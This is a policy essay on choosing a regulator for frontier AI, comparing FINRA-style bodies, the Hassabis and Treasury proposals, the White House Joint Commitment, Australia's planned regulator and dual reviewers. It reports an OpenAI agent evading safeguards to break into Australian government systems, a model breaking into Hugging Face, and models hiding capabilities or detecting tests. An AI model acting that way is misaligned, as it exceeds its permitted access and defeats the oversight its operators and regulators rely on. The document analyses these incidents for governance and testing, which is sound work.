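The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is funded by fees from its member firms and operates under public supervision. It is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers, licenses them, watches daily trading for manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). A firm that wants to sell securities to the public generally has to join, so it can't leave to avoid rules it dislikes.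 Governors from outside the industry outnumber industry representatives on the board.

The SEC supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body with the power to shut a developer out of the market would probably need the same kind of government review, and the officials conducting that review would answer to the president.

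FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm without discovering his investment fraud, which collapsed in 2008. Madoff ran the fraud through an advisory business that was largely outside FINRA's authority. The SEC had authority over that business but also missed the fraud, despite several detailed tips. Like FINRA, an AI body that could examine only models on sale could miss problems in models that companies use internally.

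### The Hassabis proposal and the Treasury plan

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. The leading developers would fund it. Fortune (2026) reports that its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. The body would choose the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier, so most startups and universities would be exempt. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*, developers would share new models with the body 30 days before release, and it would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests relevant to national security.

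Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", as SiliconANGLE quotes Hassabis, developers could release a frontier model in the United States only if it passed them. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Without a statute authorizing it, a coordinated slowdown could expose the companies to the competition lawsuits that already follow talk of a pause.

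Rivals including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis' AI standards idea (Peers, *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*). Their support suggests the plan is practical, but it may also mean the companies expect a gentle regulator. Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency like the one that oversees aviation, with the power from its first day to block releases (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) describes the disagreement as mainly about how much power Washington should have, since Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all wanted independent tests before release.

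Three days after Hassabis published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Fortune, citing Bloomberg, says the SEC would supervise the new body, while Gadinis wrote in September that it would report to a Treasury official. The SEC is better supported for the July plan, because Bloomberg was reporting on the proposal itself and Gadinis mentions it only in passing. The accounts may differ because Bessent helped develop the plan, or because the plan changed over the summer.

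Either version would leave the president in control of the supervisor. The administration doesn't appear to have published or adopted the plan, and at the end of September it chose a voluntary agreement with the companies instead.

### Five concerns about a FINRA for AI

In July, policy researchers Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations and Brookings wrote in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body modeled on FINRA could be reasonable, but they raised five concerns. Vinh Nguyen had been chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi had been chief AI adviser at NIST.

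Their concern about funding comes from the example of credit-rating agencies. Bond issuers pay these agencies to rate their bonds, and before 2008 the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. A public majority on the board, like FINRA's, reduces the danger that an overseer will favor the companies that fund it. But the public members may gradually acquire their own interests in the industry.

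Unlike FINRA, an AI body would hold secrets that make it a target for foreign spies. It would have early access to every leading model and would know which ones could help make a weapon. It might never examine the most dangerous abilities if it kept too far from the intelligence agencies, but working too closely with them could turn it into their private testing service.

One concern about legitimacy is that allied governments may not trust standards from a body that American companies fund. Nguyen and colleagues also think the public would distrust a body that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. They may be right, but adding those subjects would give a small testing body many competing mandates, and other agencies can deal with jobs and privacy.

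Developers currently decide which models outsiders may test, one release at a time and under nondisclosure agreements. A law could require access, but it couldn't produce more people who know how to test the models. Measurement is an even harder problem, because models soon get top marks on the available benchmarks, testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a developer can change a model after it passes. Any agency, old or new, would face these problems.

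Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the overseer's work among three groups. One would write the safety specifications without money from AI companies, another would build shared testing tools with industry funding, and a third would evaluate the models. This would keep companies from influencing the definition of "safe". But Carrigan's work on coordination suggests that each new boundary would make it harder for the groups to learn from one another.

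A compulsory levy could solve much of the funding problem with fewer boundaries. Each large developer would pay an amount set by law into a common fund, and the body would assign auditors to companies. A developer could then neither choose a lenient auditor nor stop paying after a bad result. The FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors would be more vulnerable to such pressure if the companies they examined chose and paid them.

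### Would a financial supervisor bring mission filtering back?

The SEC exists to protect investors, keep markets fair and help companies raise money. If it supervised an AI standards body, the body's own scientists would probably test the models, and they wouldn't bring an older mission to the work. The SEC's mission would influence the rules later, when the agency decided which ones to approve.

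Securities law requires the SEC to consider efficiency, competition and capital formation in many of its decisions. If the body wanted to delay any model that behaved differently when it detected a test, the lost revenue would be much easier to estimate than the risk of catastrophe, as under the FRONTIER Act's standard. The SEC might also prefer disclosure to prevention. A developer that told its shareholders its model could help someone make a pathogen would have met investors' need for information without reducing the danger to everyone else.

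This isn't inevitable, as the SEC's enforcement of the foreign bribery law shows. Congress could also write a separate approval test for AI rules, with catastrophic risk as the main consideration. The Treasury has more experience than the SEC in handling secrets because of its work on sanctions and foreign investment. But its main concerns are the economy and the financial system, so it would probably pay most attention to AI attacks on banks.

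Congress could choose a supervisor outside finance. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, a private nonprofit that writes and enforces standards to prevent large blackouts. Congress authorized this arrangement in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Fortune overlooks this example when it describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal power over self-regulatory bodies.

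The grid is a closer match for frontier AI than stockbroking because its regulators try to prevent rare and very large failures, but their record is mixed. After a freeze caused blackouts in Texas in 2011, staff at the two bodies recommended ways to protect power plants from the cold, but the recommendations weren't mandatory. A worse storm blacked out much of the state in February 2021, and more than 200 people died. Although the regulators had the right mission and had identified the danger ten years before that storm, mandatory cold-weather standards didn't take effect until 2023.

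### The Joint Commitment

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on 29 September 2026. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses that name.

The companies' safety commitments have four points. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball quotes a promise to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models, meaning what they can do and whether they pursue the goals their developers intend. The companies also agreed to give their oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems. Outsiders are to assess the companies' work, and an independent committee of each company's board is to review progress reports on the controls.

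Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. It doesn't cover developers that didn't sign, and it gives no official the power to stop a model. The companies hire the auditors themselves.

The promises could still have some legal effect, because the FTC or a state attorney general could treat a skipped audit as deception. The states are the more dependable enforcers, because Trump can now dismiss FTC commissioners and he left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, naming only the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Written reports to a board committee could also help shareholders who sue after a disaster, because directors couldn't easily claim that nobody had warned them.

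The requirement for empowered staff addresses a real failure. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before its models broke into Hugging Face, and that the company ignored them. But OpenAI already had a safety committee that could halt a model's release, and the break-in happened before any release. A board committee will help only if it can also stop internal tests and hears about problems in time.

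The Cato Institute's Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the joint commitment as a path toward self-regulation, though with questions still to answer. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. The administration would then have to decide who checks the auditors, and any federal official it chose would work for the president.

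## What does the choice mean for preventing catastrophes?

Even an agency independent of politicians and companies might neglect catastrophic risk, because its best work would produce almost no measurable results. Catastrophes are rare, and nobody sees the ones an agency prevents. The danger can also arise before a developer sells anything, and much of the evidence has to stay secret. Each of these facts gives an agency a reason to spend its time on other problems, even if AI oversight is its only job.

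### Why catastrophes are easy to neglect

Because catastrophes are rare, an agency's results are very weak evidence of how good it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year under a careless overseer and 0.5 percent under a careful one. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 90 percent (0.99^10) under the careless overseer and about 95 percent (0.995^10) under the careful one. Even a century without a catastrophe would be only about 1.7 times as likely under the careful overseer.

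If lawmakers can't judge an agency by its results, they will judge it by its activity, and the multitask model predicts that staff will then put their effort into whatever lawmakers count. A new AI agency wouldn't be distracted by regulating banks or fisheries, but it could still be distracted by processing reports, answering complaints and meeting deadlines.

When prevention works, people may conclude that there was nothing to prevent. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the millennium bug, and few computer systems failed on 1 January 2000. Critics called the spending a waste, with some justification, since countries that had done much less also had few failures. We still don't know how much of the work was necessary.

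One partial remedy is to stage failures. In 2015, according to a leaked finding, undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The result gave lawmakers a measure of how well the screening worked, without an actual attack.

A legislature could test the overseer by having outsiders plant dangers in AI models every year and report how many the overseer's testers caught. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a similar test for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal, but the fourth, which couldn't inspect the model's inner workings or its training data, did not. Real dangers might be harder to find than planted ones, but a low score would still be a clear warning.

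Most regulators begin work when a company sells something, applies for approval or provokes a complaint. A specialized agency could do the same if it scheduled its work around releases. It might test every release on time but never examine a model that a developer was using only internally.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers as companies, rather than particular models, because some risks come from what a developer does, such as how it guards its secret algorithms or watches for employees who might sabotage its safety systems. They point out that American law often regulates whole companies in finance and insurance. This is a point in favor of New York's choice, because bank examiners are used to looking at a whole firm.

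In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in oversight, including legal powers to see models, controls on training and internal use, and a power to stop a developer.

Secrecy makes it harder to detect when an overseer has run poor tests. A report that explains exactly how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could also help an attacker, so the public can't read it. Legislators with security clearances could read the full results, as members of Congress's intelligence committees read classified information about spy agencies' work, but they would still need independent experts to judge the tests.

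### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health system. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't learn of it until September. The *Terms of Reference* for a review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) describes the agent as a non-public model that misbehaved during an internet research task. CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) describes it as a prototype that got around its safeguards during training.

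Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) summarizes Guardian reporting that OpenAI had known about the breach since August. The agent had reached three other government systems. OpenAI sent its warning in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox.

Australia has a privacy regulator, a consumer authority and a cyber agency, and each would have seen a different case.

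The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) protects information about identifiable people. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) notes that the portal held aggregate data on health spending, and the prime minister said there was no sign that the agent had obtained personal details. The OAIC would check whether anyone could identify a patient from the statistics, and if not, its inquiry would probably end there. Australia's data breach rules would not have helped much either, because they require the organization that held the data to notify. These limits come from the OAIC's mandate rather than from reluctance to use its powers. In December, in an unrelated matter, OAIC (2026) announced the first use of its new powers to issue infringement and compliance notices.

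The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission could ask whether OpenAI had misled Australians about its safety practices. Australian suppliers must also report within two days if a consumer product may have killed or seriously injured someone, but this model had no customers and injured nobody.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), whose Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) helps organizations defend their computers, would find out how the agent got in, help fix the weakness and warn others. The ACSC has since published an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, with advice on reducing the danger. This work is useful, but it leaves potential victims responsible for protecting themselves. Police could investigate, though it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

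A specialized AI authority would first ask why the model ignored its limits, whether OpenAI's other models did the same, whether training had rewarded similar behavior, and how long the staff took to notice. It would also want proof that the company's remedy worked. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that the company's strategy chief apologized to members of parliament and described new internal measures. An authority with access to the model could test those measures instead of relying on the company's description.

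Probably no one would have been responsible for two jobs. One is deciding whether OpenAI could keep training the model. An Australian authority could threaten the company's access to the Australian market but could not easily stop work in another country. The other job is making sure that every government and developer exposed to the same problem heard about it. Each of the four authorities might pass on a warning, but none would be required to check that it arrived.

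The government initially framed its own inquiry around the visible harm. The terms of reference called the event an "AI-driven cyber incident", and PM&C shared the review with cyber officials, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments. That scope was sensible for a break-in, but rules with the same scope might not cover a model that had almost helped someone make a pathogen. The recommendations were broader and included considering compulsory reports of misaligned behavior as well as cyber incidents.

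### Australia's proposed regulator

On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator. It would enforce standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary lists six duties under consideration. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and use
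- identify and manage serious risks
- tell the government about incidents rapidly
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes

The regulator doesn't exist yet. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 and has not said how large the penalties will be. It accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but several are only to "consider" or explore a change. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June incident would have broken the new rules.

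The most important word in the proposal is "development", because the agent misbehaved before OpenAI had put the model on sale. Another useful recommendation is to encourage reports of near misses by protecting those who disclose them. Australia already limits how officials may use information that companies volunteer about cyber incidents. Near misses are far more common than catastrophes, so the regulator and its critics could count them, although a rise could mean either that models were getting worse or that companies were reporting more honestly.

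The AI Safety Institute, inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, would test the models instead of the regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Developers may be more open with testers who can't punish them, as Britain's AISI has found. But the testers would then work within a department that promotes industry, and the regulator would depend on the institute to pass on its findings quickly. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provides for the people who would do the work.

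The government has withheld the full review, apparently for national security reasons. Defence Minister Richard Marles said it showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". He may be right, but outsiders can't check his claim without seeing the review.

Britain is preparing for similar incidents without a new regulator. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) promised a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents. Such a team could limit the damage from an escaped model, but it would respond after the developer had made its mistake.

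### How the candidate homes compare

The table rates each candidate body on the six tasks of oversight, considering only catastrophic risk. Ratings marked E are based on something such a body has already done with AI, and those marked I are inferred from the body's powers, staff or work in other fields.

| Home | Standards | Information | Testing | Releases | Incidents | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
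| Data protection authority | Weak (I) | Fair (E) | Weak (I) | Fair (E) | Weak (I) | Weak (E) |
| Competition or consumer authority | Weak (I) | Good (E) | Weak (I) | Weak (I) | Weak (I) | Good (I) |
| Financial regulator | Fair (I) | Good (I) | Weak (I) | Weak (I) | Fair (I) | Good (I) |
| AI office in a commerce or technology department | Fair (I) | Fair (E) | Good (E) | Fair (E) | Fair (I) | Fair (I) |
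| Security or energy department | Fair (I) | Fair (I) | Fair (E) | Fair (I) | Good (I) | Weak (I) |
| Specialized agency | Good (I) | Good (I) | Good (I) | Good (I) | Fair (I) | Fair (I) |
| Industry body under public supervision | Good (I) | Fair (I) | Fair (I) | Weak (I) | Weak (I) | Fair (I) |

Only eight of the 42 ratings rest on evidence. Italy's privacy authority got ChatGPT withdrawn within days, but a court later annulled the authority's fine. The FTC has repeatedly demanded documents from AI companies. The good rating for testing is based mainly on AISI, and the fair rating for blocking releases is based on the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic. The Energy Department has helped test models, but mainly for nuclear dangers.

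The specialized agency has the best ratings in the table, but they are all inferences. No government has given such an agency legal power over frontier models, so there is no record of whether one would meet its deadlines or win in court.

The ratings give more support to dividing the work. The bodies that look best at imposing penalties are poor at testing, and the testing office with the best record cannot impose penalties. A legislature could leave penalties to prosecutors or a consumer authority and keep the technical tasks together, since those depend most on one another.

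### Would two reviewers be safer than one?

A legislature could also give the same task to two agencies, so that one can succeed where the other fails. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor defended such duplication in *Parallel Systems* (1985), which drew on cases from American public transport. He pointed out that it can help even if the agencies' failures are connected, as long as they don't always fail together.

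Larry Heimann's *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993) extended the argument to decisions that can go wrong in two ways. NASA, the US space agency, can launch a shuttle that isn't safe or delay one that is. If every reviewer must approve a launch, unsafe launches become rarer but needless delays become more common. If any one reviewer can approve it, the reverse happens. An agency therefore has to decide which mistake is worse before it adds a reviewer.

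Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer of AI models misses 20 percent of dangerous releases and wrongly stops 10 percent of safe ones. A second reviewer is equally good, and both must approve every release. If their errors are independent, a dangerous model gets through only when both miss it:

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4 percent

A safe model gets through only when both correctly approve it, so the share of safe models that they wrongly stop is:

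1 − (0.90 × 0.90) = 0.19, or 19 percent

The reviewers' errors probably won't be independent, though. They may have trained at the same companies, use the same tests and rely on the same information from the developer. Suppose that half of each reviewer's misses involve a danger that no existing test can detect. Both reviewers then miss the same 10 percent of dangerous releases every time. Each also misses another 10 percent for reasons of its own, which is one in nine of the remaining 90 percent. The total is:

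0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9 × 1/9) = 0.11, or 11 percent

| Arrangement | Dangerous releases missed | Safe releases wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Both must approve, independent errors | 4% | 19% |
| Both must approve, shared blind spot | 11% | 19% |
| Either can approve, independent errors | 36% | 1% |

The shared blind spot means the second reviewer catches almost half as many fewer dangerous models, but in this example it doesn't reduce the number of safe models wrongly stopped. The rarer dangerous models are, the more safe models are stopped for each extra dangerous one caught. If 2 of every 100 models are dangerous, adding an independent second reviewer wrongly stops about 28 safe models for each extra dangerous one it catches. With the shared blind spot, the figure is about 50. That could still be worthwhile if a stop means a few weeks of delay and a dangerous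 release could kill thousands of people, but not if most stops lasted for years.

The Challenger launch in January 1986 shows how several reviews can miss the same problem. The shuttle exploded, killing seven astronauts. NASA had multiple levels of approval, but the presidential commission that investigated the explosion found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know that a contractor's engineers had first advised against launching in the cold. Another official above them would have helped only if that official had a separate source of information.

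A second reviewer of AI models should therefore use different information and methods from the first, even if that makes their results harder to compare. For example, government scientists could test models using secret knowledge of weapons, while private auditors examine the developer's records and interview its staff. A law could limit wrongful stops by requiring two approvals only for models that perform well on dangerous tasks.

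Duplication may also lead to what the political scientist Scott Sagan calls "social shirking", where each reviewer does less because it expects the other to catch mistakes. Requiring both to record their conclusions before seeing each other's would help. But neither reviewer would have prevented the Medicare breach if both had started work only when OpenAI was ready to release the model.

### The case for agencies that already know the dangers

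A serious argument against building up AI expertise in one place is that governments already have agencies that understand the pathogens, chemicals, nuclear materials and computer networks through which an AI-assisted catastrophe would occur. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Agriculture Department regulate laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. The Energy Department knows which details of a nuclear weapon are secret. A virologist is much more likely than an AI researcher to notice that a model has supplied a step an attacker was missing.

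These agencies can also protect people against models that nobody supervises. An AI overseer can do little about a model once anyone can download it. Rules that make DNA suppliers screen their orders, or hospitals patch their software, work whichever model an attacker uses. A legislature with a limited budget might reasonably spend more on those defenses than on a new AI agency.

But expertise in weapons doesn't teach an agency how to test a model. A virologist who asks a model dangerous questions and gets harmless answers might conclude that it is safe, when it is refusing or hiding what it can do. AI specialists know how to get around a refusal and look for signs of concealment. Existing agencies are also poorly suited to handling loss of control, because it need not begin with a known weapon or a human attacker. The cyber agency could deal with the break-in to the Medicare portal, but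 nobody at a biological or nuclear agency would have had a reason to examine that model.

The two kinds of expertise work best together, as they did in the nuclear filter that Anthropic built with the Energy Department. In November 2024, the office that later became CAISI set up a task force on national security testing with the Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Health departments. In such arrangements, though, each department can call its experts back when it gets busy. A law could require the departments to lend named specialists for fixed terms, which would avoid the case-by-case borrowing that slowed Britain's Building Safety Regulator.

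### Safeguards for any host

Lawmakers who have to choose between an existing regulator and a new agency without good evidence can still make the choice less risky, probably most of all by giving the regulator an explicit duty to prevent catastrophes. The duty should name biological, chemical and cyber attacks and loss of control separately, and it should cover development and internal use as well as sales. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had an explicit duty to write a mortgage rule, which the Federal Reserve had only been permitted to write. In the United States, a court can order an agency to do something that a statute clearly requires, but will rarely tell it how to use its discretion. A duty to "consider" catastrophic risk would therefore be much weaker than a duty to test for each danger and report every year.

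Protected funds would keep the host department from spending the testing budget on complaints or export promotion. A levy on large developers could provide the money, or the legislature could approve a separate budget that the host can't transfer. Money alone doesn't ensure effort, as the Fed's mortgage record showed, so the law should also require the office to publish how many staff work on each danger, much as the Coast Guard reports hours for each mission. Those figures can reveal neglect even when test results are secret.

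If the AI oversight office had its own head, someone inside the host department would have a reason to defend its work. The head should control hiring and be able to report to the legislature without the department's approval. Congress gave FEMA's head similar direct access to the president, but nobody can separate the effect of that change from the effects of better leadership and more money. A separate head would protect the office from the department's other priorities much better than from politics, since a hostile president could replace the head.

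A duty to respond to test results would make them harder to ignore. The US transportation secretary, for example, must reply in writing to each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board within 90 days and explain any rejection. An official who received a warning about an AI model would need a much shorter deadline, perhaps a few days if release was near. Legislators with clearances could receive the secret parts of the reply. The official could still decide to do nothing, but would leave a signed explanation that investigators could read after a disaster.

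Finally, the law could set a date for reviewing which agency should oversee frontier AI, much as Germany has done for its AI arrangements. Lawmakers should choose the measures of performance before the review starts, because an agency's supporters and critics will otherwise pick whichever ones suit them. Useful measures would include the share of deliberately planted dangers that testers caught, how long officials took to act on a warning, and the number of staff working on each risk.

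A planned review could itself make hiring harder, since good researchers may not want to join an office that could move in two years. The law could reduce that worry by guaranteeing that staff, funds and testing agreements would move together. It should also let the reviewers recommend against moving, because a well-run office can lose a year of work to an unnecessary move.
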